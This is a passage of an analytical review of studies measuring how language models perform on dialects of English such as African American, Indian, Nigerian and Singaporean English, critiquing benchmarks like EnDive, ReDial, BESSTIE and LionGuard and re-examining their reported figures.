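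In the second check, people reviewed 400 decisions by the model that compared meanings. They found a precision of 83.6%, so about one in six of the changes it accepted had altered the meaning. The model's instructions were to ignore missing prepositions. Most questions went through more than one change, so errors could build up. The small losses on the knowledge tests suggest that many of these errors did not affect the answer.

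### Free rewriting by GPT-4o

EnDive covers AAE, Chicano English, Indian English, Jamaican English and Singlish, with 12 tasks in language understanding, programming, maths and logic. Gupta and colleagues discarded any GPT-4o rewrite that was too similar to the original, defined as a BLEU score above 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. This made the benchmark harder and less typical of ordinary writing. For Indian English, the filter removed 60% of the BoolQ questions and 70% of those in FOLIO, a logic test. For Jamaican English, it removed at most 0.5% of each. The Indian English scores therefore cover only the minority of questions that GPT-4o had altered most.

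These are the average scores, in per cent, of two of the seven models when they reasoned step by step:

| Variety | Gemini 2.5 Pro, SAE | Gemini 2.5 Pro, dialect | GPT-4o, SAE | GPT-4o, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 92.1 | 88.9 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Chicano English | 92.3 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 80.4 |
| Indian English | 92.2 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
| Jamaican English | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 82.5 |
| Singlish | 92.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 82.4 |

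The other models were o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B. Some of their figures are unreliable. The largest gap in the paper is 12.4 points, for GPT-4o-mini in Indian English, but averaging the model's scores on the individual tasks gives a gap of about 3. GPT-4o-mini's SAE score on GSM8K is 58.3%, far below its score in every dialect, whereas a February 2025 preprint by Gupta and colleagues reported 88.9%. For o1, the FOLIO scores are identical to those on another task, and the scores on two more logic tasks are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

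### Changed questions and caricature

Native speakers rated 120 of EnDive's rewrites an average of 6.3 out of 7 for keeping the meaning. That is a better check than in either of the other studies, because Pan and colleagues relied on the speaker checks done for Multi-VALUE. But the whole set has more than 40,000 examples, according to the EnDive website, and the average can be high even if a small share of questions changed meaning. Three such questions in a hundred could be enough to produce a 3-point gap.

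Rewriting changed the meaning of some of the published examples. GPT-4o turned "Did anyone go to that party?" into "Ain't no one gone to that party, huh?" The correct answer in the key is "no", meaning that nobody went. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "yes", which Gupta and colleagues count as a failure to understand the dialect. But "yes" is a reasonable way to agree that nobody went, much like the Nigerian "Yes" in reply to a negative question. In "He don't work on Mondays, right?", the rewriting also reversed the question while the answer key stayed the same.

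Losses are largest on WSC, which asks the model to work out what a pronoun refers to. Without WSC, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap in AAE falls from 3.2 points to 1.3. Trans-EnV found its largest losses on WinoGrande, a test of the same kind. Such questions often depend on a single word. In the classic example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", replacing "big" with a vaguer word can make it impossible to tell what "it" refers to. Damage from the rewriting is the likelier reason that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.3% to 64.1% in Chicano English, the variety with the smallest losses under Multi-VALUE's rules. Models may also find pronouns harder in dialect, but that would not explain such a large drop in this variety.

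The rewrites also contain a lot of caricature. In the Chicano English maths problems, friends become "homies" and sentences open with "So like" or "So check it out". In one AAE problem, a character's house becomes her "crib". People who speak these varieties may use such words with friends, but few would type them into a maths question. The set labelled "Jamaican English" is full of Patois, the island's creole, as in "All di people dem weh live inna Lawton Park", so it tests a variety further from SAE than the label suggests.

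Gupta and colleagues had other language models compare EnDive's wording with Multi-VALUE's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose EnDive's about 99% of the time. This is weak evidence that EnDive's wording is authentic. Multi-VALUE's sentences are often clumsy, but a model may also choose sentences that match its own version of a dialect, accurate or not.

Pan and colleagues and EnDive both asked GPT-4o-mini to answer BoolQ questions without step-by-step reasoning, so their results allow a direct comparison of rule-based changes with free rewriting by GPT-4o. Under Pan and colleagues' rules, the model's score fell by 1.9 points in AAE, 2.3 in Indian English and 3.1 in Singlish. In EnDive, which used GPT-4o's rewriting, it fell by 1.7, 2.0 and 2.1. EnDive used at most 1,000 BoolQ questions per dialect, so differences of about a point could be chance. The gap between the two methods was larger for Chicano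 English, with a loss of 1.1 points under the rules and 2.9 after GPT-4o's rewriting.

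## ReDial and reasoning problems rewritten by African American English speakers

ReDial is a set of 1,216 parallel prompts in SAE and AAE. AAE speakers did the rewriting, which should avoid both the clumsy sentences of a rule-based program and the caricature that GPT-4o wrote for EnDive. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, used ReDial to test 13 models on coding, logic, maths and planning. They ran the tests between September and December 2024, so the scores cover only models from that period, but Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, still found a dialect gap on newer models such as GPT-5.5.

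### How speakers rewrote the problems

The problems come from seven existing benchmarks:

| Task | Benchmarks | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | HumanEval, MBPP | 314 |
| Logic | LogicBench, FOLIO | 362 |
| Maths | GSM8K, SVAMP | 300 |
| Planning | AsyncHow | 240 |

Thirteen self-described proficient AAE speakers rewrote the problems, and those who worked on the coding problems had a background in computer science. All of them could add filler words but had to leave numbers, units, names and code unchanged. The editing page blocked copying and pasting to discourage them from using a chatbot.

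One AAE speaker rewrote each prompt, and a second checked that it sounded natural. People who don't speak AAE then checked that the rewrite kept the essential information. GPT-4o then judged each pair of original and rewritten prompts three times, and a person reviewed any pair it rejected all three times. The eleven rewriters who gave personal details were all between 23 and 35 and had degrees, and nine were men, so the prompts represent a fairly narrow group of AAE speakers.

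This is one of the maths problems in both versions:

| SAE | AAE |
|---|---|
| John is raising money for a school trip. | John been raisin' money fo' a school trip. |
| He has applied for help from the school, | He done ask the school fo' help, |
| which has decided to cover half the cost of the trip. | and they decided they gon' be coverin' half the trip cost. |
| How much money is John missing if he has $50 and the trip costs $300? | How much money John be missin' if he got $50, and the trip cost $300. |

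The answer is $100 in both. The habitual "be" in the last line is a little surprising, since John has only one shortfall. The writer may use "be" more widely than grammars of AAE allow, or may have overdone the dialect because the task was to write in it.

The speakers also rewrote the instructions for each problem. Outside the coding tasks, the model has to put its answer between two markers so that a program can find it. In the AAE version of John's problem, this instruction became a request to "wrap it up" inside them, so the model has to follow an informal instruction as well as do the maths.

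ReDial also contains some plain mistakes. Yang found 15 duplicate planning problems and one duplicate coding problem. In several coding problems, an automatic replacement of function names had overwritten an ordinary word, so the task in one was to find a number in the "newman conway python_function" instead of the Newman–Conway sequence.

### The losses, and where they come from

The 13 models' average pass rate with a plain prompt fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE. Every model did worse in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for all except Llama-3-8B (McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons).

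The table gives the results for some of the stronger models. The last two columns show the net loss in problems solved, calculated from the pass rates on each benchmark.

| Model | SAE | AAE | Planning problems lost (of 240) | Other problems lost (of 976) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 4 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 113 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 20 | 61 |
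| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67 | 11 |
| Average of all 13 | 59.7% | 52.9% | 22 | 61 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o has the largest gap of any model, at 11.6 points. But 113 of the 141 problems it lost, or 80%, are planning problems, which make up only a fifth of the benchmark. Outside planning, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each lost 28 problems, a gap of 2.9 points. These totals match by coincidence. Claude solved 11 more coding problems in AAE than in SAE but lost 39 in logic and maths, while GPT-4o lost some in all three categories. For the average model, planning accounts for about a quarter of the loss.

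The paper's summary tables have the logic and maths labels swapped. As printed, GPT-4o's four task scores would give an overall SAE pass rate of 83.8%, not the reported 83.2%. Swapping the labels gives the reported rate and matches the paper's separate results for each source benchmark. With the correct labels, GPT-4o's pass rate barely fell in maths (93.3% to 93.0%) but fell 5 points in logic (81.8% to 76.8%). The average model lost about 6 points in each.

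### Why GPT-4o failed at planning

A planning problem lists steps, the time each one takes and any required order, and asks for the shortest total time. In one example, someone going fishing drives to a shop (10 minutes), compares rods (30), buys a rod (5) and bait (5), drives to a lake (20) and rents a boat (15). The answer is 80 minutes, 5 less than the sum of the steps, because the prompt specifies infinite resources and nothing requires buying the rod before the bait, so both purchases can happen at the same time.

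The AAE version has the same steps and times. The main change is in the ordering rules, where "Step 1 must precede step 2" becomes "You gotta deal with 1 before hittin' the 2".

GPT-4o solved 188 of the 240 planning problems in SAE but only 75 in AAE. When Lin and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step, it solved 183 in SAE and 159 in AAE. So it could understand most of the AAE problems it had got wrong. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o may have written out its working for the SAE problems without being told to, but answered many of the AAE ones straight away. If so, much of the gap under that prompt comes from how the wording affected the way GPT-4o replied, and comparatively little from a failure to understand AAE.

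Wording can also make a model score much higher in AAE than in SAE. On the GSM8K maths problems, Llama-3.1-70B solved 102 of 150 in SAE and 138 in AAE. The rewritten instructions probably happened to suit the model, since it is unlikely to understand AAE better than SAE.

### What the follow-up tests rule out

When models were told to reason step by step, the gap grew for seven of the twelve that Lin and colleagues tested with and without the instruction. GPT-4's gap rose from 6.7 points to 11.5. The average across all twelve barely changed, from 7.2 points to 7.0. Skipping reasoning steps therefore can't be the general cause of the gap, though it may explain much of GPT-4o's.

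The ReDial researchers also asked models to restate each problem in Standard English before answering it. This generally raised scores in both varieties, but AAE scores with restating were still lower than Standard English scores without it, so prompting models to translate is not enough to close the gap. The longer replies also cost more to generate. The test can't show whether the models fail at understanding or at reasoning, because a model that misreads the AAE prompt will carry the misreading into the restatement.

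Another test asked whether AAE is hard for models simply because it is unfamiliar. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. If a text has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Llama-3.1-70B's average perplexity was 9.4 on the SAE prompts and 17.5 on the AAE prompts.

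Lin and colleagues added more and more typos to the SAE prompts until the prompts' perplexity exceeded that of the AAE prompts. At the same perplexity, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium still did worse on AAE than on misspelt SAE. The unpredictability of the text alone therefore doesn't explain these two models' lower performance on AAE.

The paper also concludes that difficulty in understanding the text isn't the only cause, but perplexity is too poor a measure of understanding to support that conclusion. A typo can raise perplexity a lot and still be easy to understand, while a model can completely misunderstand a phrase made of common words that has low perplexity.

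To find out how much grammar matters, the researchers used Multi-VALUE to insert AAE features into the SAE prompts at four densities, up to the maximum. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Phi-3 models. Performance generally fell further as they added more features, so grammar contributes. But even at the maximum density, every model except Phi-3-Mini lost less than it did on the prompts rewritten by AAE speakers, so grammar can't be the whole explanation.

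Comparing the speakers' rewrites with rule-made versions of the same problems gives the best evidence so far on whether rule-made text overstates the performance gap. Here the rules produced a smaller gap than the speakers' rewrites did. Some of the difference must come from AAE vocabulary and phrasing, which the rules leave out. Some may have little to do with dialect, since the speakers also added filler and reworded the instructions.

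Lin and colleagues identified the words and characters that best distinguish the two versions. The top five were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". GPT-4o's performance dropped more on prompts that contained more of these features, with a rank correlation of −0.32. For a list of 12 well-known AAE features such as "finna" (about to), the correlation was −0.26. Both correlations are modest, and the planning problems may inflate them. Planning prompts can repeat "gotta" in every ordering rule, as the fishing example does, and GPT-4o's performance also dropped most on these prompts, perhaps for another reason.

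### Misread instructions and faulty questions

Wrong answers can have very different causes. Every coding prompt tells the model to name its function "python_function". In one AAE prompt, this became "you gon' write a python function, python_function", and GPT-4o treated it as a general description of the task rather than an instruction about the name. The tests call the function by name, so a correct program with another name would fail, and the benchmark would count working code as a failure to solve the problem.

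The same mistake might explain some of the other coding losses. Phi-3-Small's pass rate on MBPP fell from 63.3% to 16.7%, which seems too large a drop for a model that lost only about 5 points on the GSM8K maths problems.

In another case, the question itself seems to be at fault. A maths problem in AAE says that a man sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and then that on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o identified the contradiction between these statements but couldn't resolve it. Lin and colleagues treat this as a failure of reasoning in dialect, because 15 should be Sunday's total. But the AAE version says "15 more" right after comparing Sunday's gingerbread sales with Saturday's, so it is natural to read it as 15 more than on Saturday, as GPT-4o did. The person who rewrote the problem probably added "more" by accident, and none of the checks caught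 it.

Unless mistakes like this are common, they can explain only a small part of a 7-point average gap. They matter more for the best models. The o1 model's gap is 32 problems out of 1,216, so a few dozen faulty rewrites could produce most of it.

### Whether reinforcement learning made o1 more robust

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. o1's gap was 2.6 points, compared with 11.6 for GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues infer that this kind of training, together with the extra computation o1 uses when answering, can make models more robust to dialect but doesn't completely solve the problem.

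The comparison is weak evidence for that. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning is a fairer match for o1, and its gap was 4.3 points. Outside planning, o1, plain GPT-4o and GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning each lost 28 of the 976 problems. In logic, o1 lost 23, compared with 18 for plain GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. So o1's advantage is confined to planning, where it lost 4 problems and GPT-4o lost 24 with step-by-step reasoning and 113 without it.

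Even in planning, reinforcement learning is only one possible cause. The two models may also differ in pre-training data, other fine-tuning and computation per answer. A model that solves 94% of the planning problems in SAE is probably also capable enough to handle some harder wording. Isolating the effect would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same amount of reasoning allowed each time.

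### Larger losses on exam questions

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, found a much bigger gap for GPT-4. They used a language model to convert 2,850 MMLU exam questions and 1,333 logic questions into AAE, with a prompt that listed 11 features of AAE grammar and vocabulary. They then tested seven models, which had to explain their reasoning in SAE before choosing an answer.

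| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo in SAE | GPT-4 Turbo in AAE | Average loss over seven models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 |

The paper's text gives average losses of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. The social science figure is a relative loss. The humanities figure doesn't match the paper's results, which show a relative loss of 15.5% in the humanities as well.

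These losses are several times larger than those from applying grammatical rules, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score by 1.8 points in AAE. The conversion method probably explains much of the difference, because it reworded the answer options as well as the questions and changed more than grammar. In the converted version of one computing question about remote procedure calls, "hold weight" means "is true", and an answer option uses "can't holler at" to mean that a remote procedure call can't call procedures in another programming language.

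To check whether the conversion preserved meaning, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo turn 100 of the converted questions back into SAE. Two people and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the originals and judged that 93.7% had kept their meaning. If the other 6.3% all became unanswerable, they could account for up to about 6 of the 10.7 points that GPT-4 Turbo lost on MMLU. The check is imprecise because GPT-4 Turbo could repair a faulty question while converting it back, or damage a good one. AAE speakers rated the converter's output 8.0 out of 10 for realism, but they were rating general sentences, not exam questions.

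### Differences in the explanations

The explanations also differed, even though all of them were supposed to be in SAE. Zhou and colleagues scored them for reading ease on a scale of 0 to 100, where shorter sentences and words give a higher score. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations averaged 40.5 for SAE questions and 48.5 for AAE questions. All seven models wrote easier explanations for AAE questions, by 4.6 to 11.2 points, although most used about the same number of words for both. The explanations for AAE questions also had more pronouns and more words about social life and positive feelings, while those for SAE questions had more words expressing certainty.

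The researchers regard the simpler explanations as a probable sign of harmful bias. They would be one if the models left out content because they treated AAE speakers as unable to follow it, but a reading-ease score doesn't distinguish a shallower explanation from a clearer one. The explanations could also be simpler because models tend to reuse the words of a question, and the AAE questions had simpler words.

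The researchers asked 63 questions ten times each, and every model changed its answer more often when the question was in AAE. GPT-4 Turbo's average accuracy over the ten attempts was 88% in SAE and 76% in AAE, so the accuracy gap doesn't come from one unlucky answer per question.

### Prompts that narrow the gap

Zhou and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU:

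| Added instruction | SAE | AAE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 |
| Write clearly for speakers of any variety | 82.3% | 72.4% | 9.9 |
| Act as a teacher of students from varied language backgrounds | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 |
| Consider the question's linguistic and cultural context | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 |
| Expect dialect and apply its grammar | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 |
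| Elements of all four | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 |

The combined instruction more than halved the gap without lowering the SAE score, and GPT-3.5's gap fell from 6.8 points to 2.9. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was a native speaker of the dialect, its scores fell. The successful prompts told the model what to expect from the user and did not ask it to act as a speaker of the dialect.

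GPT-4 Turbo also regained 7 points in AAE with the added instruction, so the faulty conversions can't explain the whole gap, because an instruction can't restore information that a question has lost. Users are unlikely to add it to every question, but a developer could put it in the standing instructions that an assistant receives before each conversation.

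## Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English in speakers' own words

The AAE speakers who wrote ReDial worked from existing SAE problems. For Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English, researchers have mostly used reviews, tweets, forum comments and other text that people had already posted online. This text doesn't contain the errors that programs introduce or the caricature that chatbots produce, but there is no SAE version to compare it with. If a model scores lower on Indian comments than on Australian ones, the Indian comments may be harder for reasons other than dialect.

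Even a real drop in performance can have several causes. The model may fail to recognise the grammar, the words, or a reference to a local politician or film. Its answer may also be right and the answer key wrong, because people often disagree about whether a comment is sarcastic.

### Indian English: sentiment and sarcasm

In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain. One native speaker per country labelled each text as positive or negative, and as sarcastic or not. The researchers then fine-tuned nine models, from BERT-Large to Qwen2.5-72B, on each country's texts and tested them on other texts from the same country.

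The table shows the average F-score of the nine models. The F-score reflects both how many texts of a class a model finds and how many it wrongly puts in that class. This version weights the two classes equally, even if one is rare.

| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

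None of the three varieties is Standard American English (SAE), so these results don't measure the gap between SAE and other dialects. But models seem to do badly on Indian English, especially on the reviews.

However, the 30-point gap between Australian and Indian reviews is hard to reconcile with an earlier trial in the same paper, in which the researchers trained DistilBERT, a small 2019 model, to tell 2-star reviews from 4-star ones. It scored 0.79 on Australian reviews, 0.81 on British and 0.76 on Indian, so the Indian score was only 3 to 5 points lower than the others. The main experiment used annotators' labels instead of stars, and larger models, some of which seem to have trained badly. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.45 across the three countries' reviews, about what it would get by calling every review positive (0.43). Its scores were probably lowest on the Indian or British reviews, since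 the Australian average across models could hardly have reached 0.94 otherwise. But Qwen's failure can't explain the whole gap, because even if it had scored as low as 0.2 on the Indian reviews, leaving it out would raise the Indian average only to about 0.70.

The sarcasm scores may reflect the training data more than the variety of English. About 42% of the Australian comments were sarcastic, compared with 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian ones. That gave the models roughly 740 sarcastic Australian comments to learn from, but only about 220 from each of the other two countries, whose scores are 2 points apart. Indian comments were also much shorter, averaging 27 words against 52 for the Australian ones, and one of the Indian forums was for Bollywood gossip.

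Noisy labels are a poor explanation for the difference between India and Australia. A second speaker relabelled 50 texts from each country. Agreement beyond chance was slightly higher for India than for Australia, at 0.65 against 0.61 for sentiment and 0.51 against 0.47 for sarcasm. Britain's was highest, at 0.79 and 0.63. Agreement on sarcasm was still too low for any model to score close to 1 in any of the varieties.

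To look for the role of grammar and vocabulary, Srirag and colleagues read texts that Mistral-Small had misclassified:

| Country | Texts read | Dialect features | Local colloquial expressions | Cases needing more context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 70 | 9 | 28 | 6 |
| Britain | 53 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| India | 90 | 97 | 33 | 3 |

They conclude that regional features make Indian English difficult for Mistral. But they don't compare these counts with the counts for texts it classified correctly. If those texts also have about one dialect feature each, the features may be unrelated to the errors.

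Another experiment in the same paper suggests that grammar isn't the main obstacle, at least for sentiment. Mistral's sentiment scores stayed fairly stable when it was fine-tuned on one country's texts and tested on another's, but its sarcasm scores fell. Unfamiliar grammar should lower both. Sarcasm depends more on local events and conventions, although differences in forum topics could also explain the pattern.

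It is also uncertain how distinctive the texts are. An Indian and a British annotator tried to identify which country each of 300 texts came from, and their agreement with each other was only 0.26. They agreed most often on the Indian texts. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark, acknowledges that not everyone who posts reviews in a country writes in its variety of English.

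### Slang from Australia and India

In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested vocabulary more directly. They took slang from Wiktionary, and definitions and example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can submit entries. One native speaker per variety then removed wrong or irrelevant entries, leaving 313 Australian phrases and 64 Indian ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote four short scenes for each phrase, so only the Urban Dictionary half of the test is in people's own words.

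The researchers blanked out the slang and gave models three tasks:

- fill the blank with any word or phrase
- do the same after being told that the answer is Australian or Indian slang
- choose the answer from four slang phrases of the same variety

On average, models gave the exact phrase 2% of the time in the first task and 4% in the second. These figures are a poor measure of comprehension. For example, "i'd rather ride on the ____ as opposed to taking the stairs" has several good answers, and the models weren't asked for slang in the first task.

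The multiple-choice task is more informative. Only the four generative models took it, and guessing would give 25%. These are their scores on the Urban Dictionary examples:

| Model | Australian (374 blanks) | Indian (77 blanks) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-1B | 38.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.4% | 36.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2% | 79.2% |

Accuracy across both halves of the test averaged 54% for Indian slang and 44% for Australian slang. This reverses the order in BESSTIE, where Indian English had the lowest scores. Dilsiz and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more Indian slang or text in a similar style. The Indian phrases may also be easier. "Prepone" is easy to work out from "postpone", while nothing in "amber fluid" clearly suggests beer. With 64 Indian phrases, a few easy ones noticeably raise the accuracy.

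The wrong options can also give away the answer. One question asks what bit someone, with the options "mossie", "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". A model can rule out "ripping" and "munted" from the grammar without knowing any Australian slang.

For the error analysis, native speakers sorted OLMo's worst answers in the first task, 30 from each half of the test for each variety:

| Error | Example (phrase → model's answer) | Australian (of 60) | Indian (of 60) |
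|---|---|---|---|
| Literal equivalent | "maggot bag" → "pie" | 5 | 8 |
| General equivalent | "absolute unit" → "behemoth" | 7 | 15 |
| Related but different meaning | "bogan" → "heavy metal band" | 10 | 10 |
| Misread situation | "a kangaroo loose in the top paddock" → "more to this picture" | 11 | 16 |
| Unrelated or incoherent | "amber fluid" → "34" | 27 | 11 |

The paper concludes that models mostly understand the meaning but fail to produce the regional phrase. The counts only weakly support this, since only the first two types of error, 35 of the 120, clearly keep the meaning. The unrelated answers also don't show that OLMo is worse at Australian slang. Of these 27 answers, 19 come from the Urban Dictionary half, where the 30 worst answers are the bottom 8% of the Australian set but the bottom 39% of the Indian set. The Australian answers would therefore look worse even if the model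 knew both kinds of slang equally well.

All seven models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results also say little about the large assistants that most people use.

### Nigerian slang and Pidgin questions

Wuraola, Dethlefs and Marciniak (2024), in *Understanding Slang with LLMs*, tested larger models on slang from Nigeria and Britain. They compiled about 240 terms from websites and asked each model to paraphrase them one at a time, naming the country in the prompt. They then compared the answers with the websites' definitions:

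| Model | Nigerian terms correct | British terms correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 92% | 98% |
| Gemini | 81% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 76% |

Because the models were given single terms, this difference must come from vocabulary, not sentence grammar. It is unclear whether the Nigerian terms were as common in Nigeria as the British ones were in Britain, which matters because obscure terms are harder whichever country they come from.

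The researchers also looked at 2,253 Nigerian and 592 British tweets about climate change that contained slang. DistilRoBERTa, a small classifier, assigned each tweet one of seven emotion labels before and after the researchers replaced the slang with a model's paraphrase. It often labelled tweets with "wahala" as neutral, then changed the label to fear when the word was replaced with "trouble". A plausible explanation is that the classifier had not learned what "wahala" means.

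Wuraola and colleagues report that paraphrasing shifted emotion labels more for the Nigerian tweets than for the British ones overall, but their results show similar shifts for both. With Gemini's paraphrases, for example, the number of tweets labelled as joy rose by 115% for Nigeria and 116% for Britain. The new labels also aren't necessarily more accurate. When Llama 3 paraphrased "fall hand" (to disappoint) as "fall from grace", the label changed from fear to joy. The human labels aren't a reliable way to tell which label is right, because agreement among the five raters was only 0.41.

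A later experiment better supports vocabulary and local knowledge as causes. Wuraola, Marciniak and Dethlefs, in *SLANG-GraphRAG*, gave language models slang definitions, regional usage and the surrounding conversation, and found that emotion classification improved significantly. The lack of such knowledge was therefore part of the problem, though the extra context may also have helped. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Translating Nigerian Slang* (2026) compared five chatbots with human translators and found that the chatbots still fell short on cultural and contextual meaning.

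Much of this slang is Nigerian Pidgin. In one of the tweets, the writer warns that if it snows in Nigeria "wahala go dey oo" (there will be trouble), a clause with Pidgin grammar. The results are therefore weak evidence about educated Nigerian English.

*That Ain't Right*, a question-answering study by Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), has the same problem. Its "West African English" is West African Pidgin, which Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, in *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, describe as the form the BBC uses for audiences in several countries. Software also produced the AAE and Pidgin versions of the questions, using an online tool for AAE and a translation model for Pidgin, and a speaker then reviewed them. The study's advantage is that its questions are parallel across varieties.

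The researchers sent 100 factual questions in each variety to three models, and three people graded the answers. On the answers that all three graded, agreement was 0.89, so noisy grading is not a serious concern here. The error rates were:

| Model | SAE | AAE | West African Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

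On average, the models made about 2 more errors per hundred questions in AAE and 10 more in Pidgin. The error rate in SAE is high partly because the models answered reading-test questions without seeing the passages, and because some of the official answers are out of date.

Coggins and colleagues report significant accuracy losses in Pidgin for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.032) and Grok (p = 0.007). But their test treats the SAE error rate as exactly known, although it comes from 100 questions, and ignores that the same questions were asked in both varieties. McNemar's test accounts for this pairing, but it requires the number of questions on which a model's answer changed between right and wrong. Under that test, GPT-4o-mini's 10-point loss would be significant only if at most 26 of the 100 answers changed in this way, and Grok's 13-point loss only if at most 44 did.

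One model mistook the exclamation "Chai" in a question about NASA for a scientist's name. This is a vocabulary error, but few people would put an exclamation in a factual question, so the translation may have made the question odd as well as unfamiliar.

None of these studies tests educated Nigerian English on its own. The word-guessing game transcripts that Ryan and colleagues used come closer, but they don't have the same content in each variety.

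### Singlish and content moderation

There is little evidence on how well models understand speaker-written Singlish in general tasks. Pan and colleagues tested knowledge and reasoning on Singlish generated by rules, which lacks Singlish words. *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language* (2026) measures how closely models imitate Singlish messages, not whether they understand them.

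Two older projects did use speakers' own sentences. *Universal Dependencies Parsing for Colloquial Singaporean English* (2017) labelled the grammar of 1,200 sentences from a Singaporean forum, chosen because it had plenty of Singlish. Even there, only 1,977 of the first 10,000 sentences contained distinctively Singlish words. In *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation* (2024), a translation system turned "cham liao we copy theirs sia how ar" into "that this we them no what ar". A human translated it as "oh no we copy theirs what do we do". The system lost even the ordinary English words "copy theirs", so Singlish vocabulary can't be the only problem. This was a research system, and a current chatbot may do far better.

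Most of the other evidence comes from content moderation, where a program classifies text as safe or unsafe. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) collected 138,000 comments from a Singaporean forum and Reddit. Understanding some of them takes local knowledge as well as vocabulary. For example, "ceca", from the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, is a slur for Indian nationals, so a model could associate the word with the agreement and still miss the insult.

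Foo and Khoo had GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2 label the comments and trained a classifier on those where all three agreed. The classifier beat widely used moderation tools by 14% at deciding whether a text was safe. But the test labels came from the same three models, which gave the classifier an advantage unrelated to Singlish.

In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a successor to LionGuard and tested it on Singaporean and general English texts. These are some of its F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. Slightly more than half of the texts in the first test are forum comments rewritten by GPT-4o-mini.

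| Moderation tool | Singaporean comments and rewrites | RabakBench (Singlish) | BeaverTails (general) | OpenAI's test set (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 77.1 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 57.1 | 69.6 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 53.8 | 66.0 | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 27.1 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 82.2 |

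The tests differ in topic, in the share of unsafe texts and in what counts as unsafe, so the lower scores on the left may not reflect a dialect gap. Azure scored higher on RabakBench than on BeaverTails. OpenAI's tool scored 89.6 on SGHateCheck, another Singlish test, which is higher than its score on any of the four general English tests.

Changing the training data also had a large effect. A classifier of the same design averaged 80.3 when trained on Singaporean comments, 45.3 on public English datasets and 81.5 on both. Tan and colleagues conclude that local data matters most, which is good practical advice for a Singaporean moderation tool. But the local comments differ from the public data in topics and labelling as well as language, so the 35-point difference doesn't measure how difficult Singlish is.

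Their most useful clue about causes is a test that added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of capitals to RabakBench's Singlish texts. The score of OpenAI's tool fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while LionGuard 2's fell only from 87.1 to 85.6. The variety and content stayed the same, so surface noise alone can lower a tool's score by almost 12 points. Informal forum posts often have unusual spelling, which could lower tools' scores on them even where the grammar and vocabulary cause no trouble.

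### What a matched test would need

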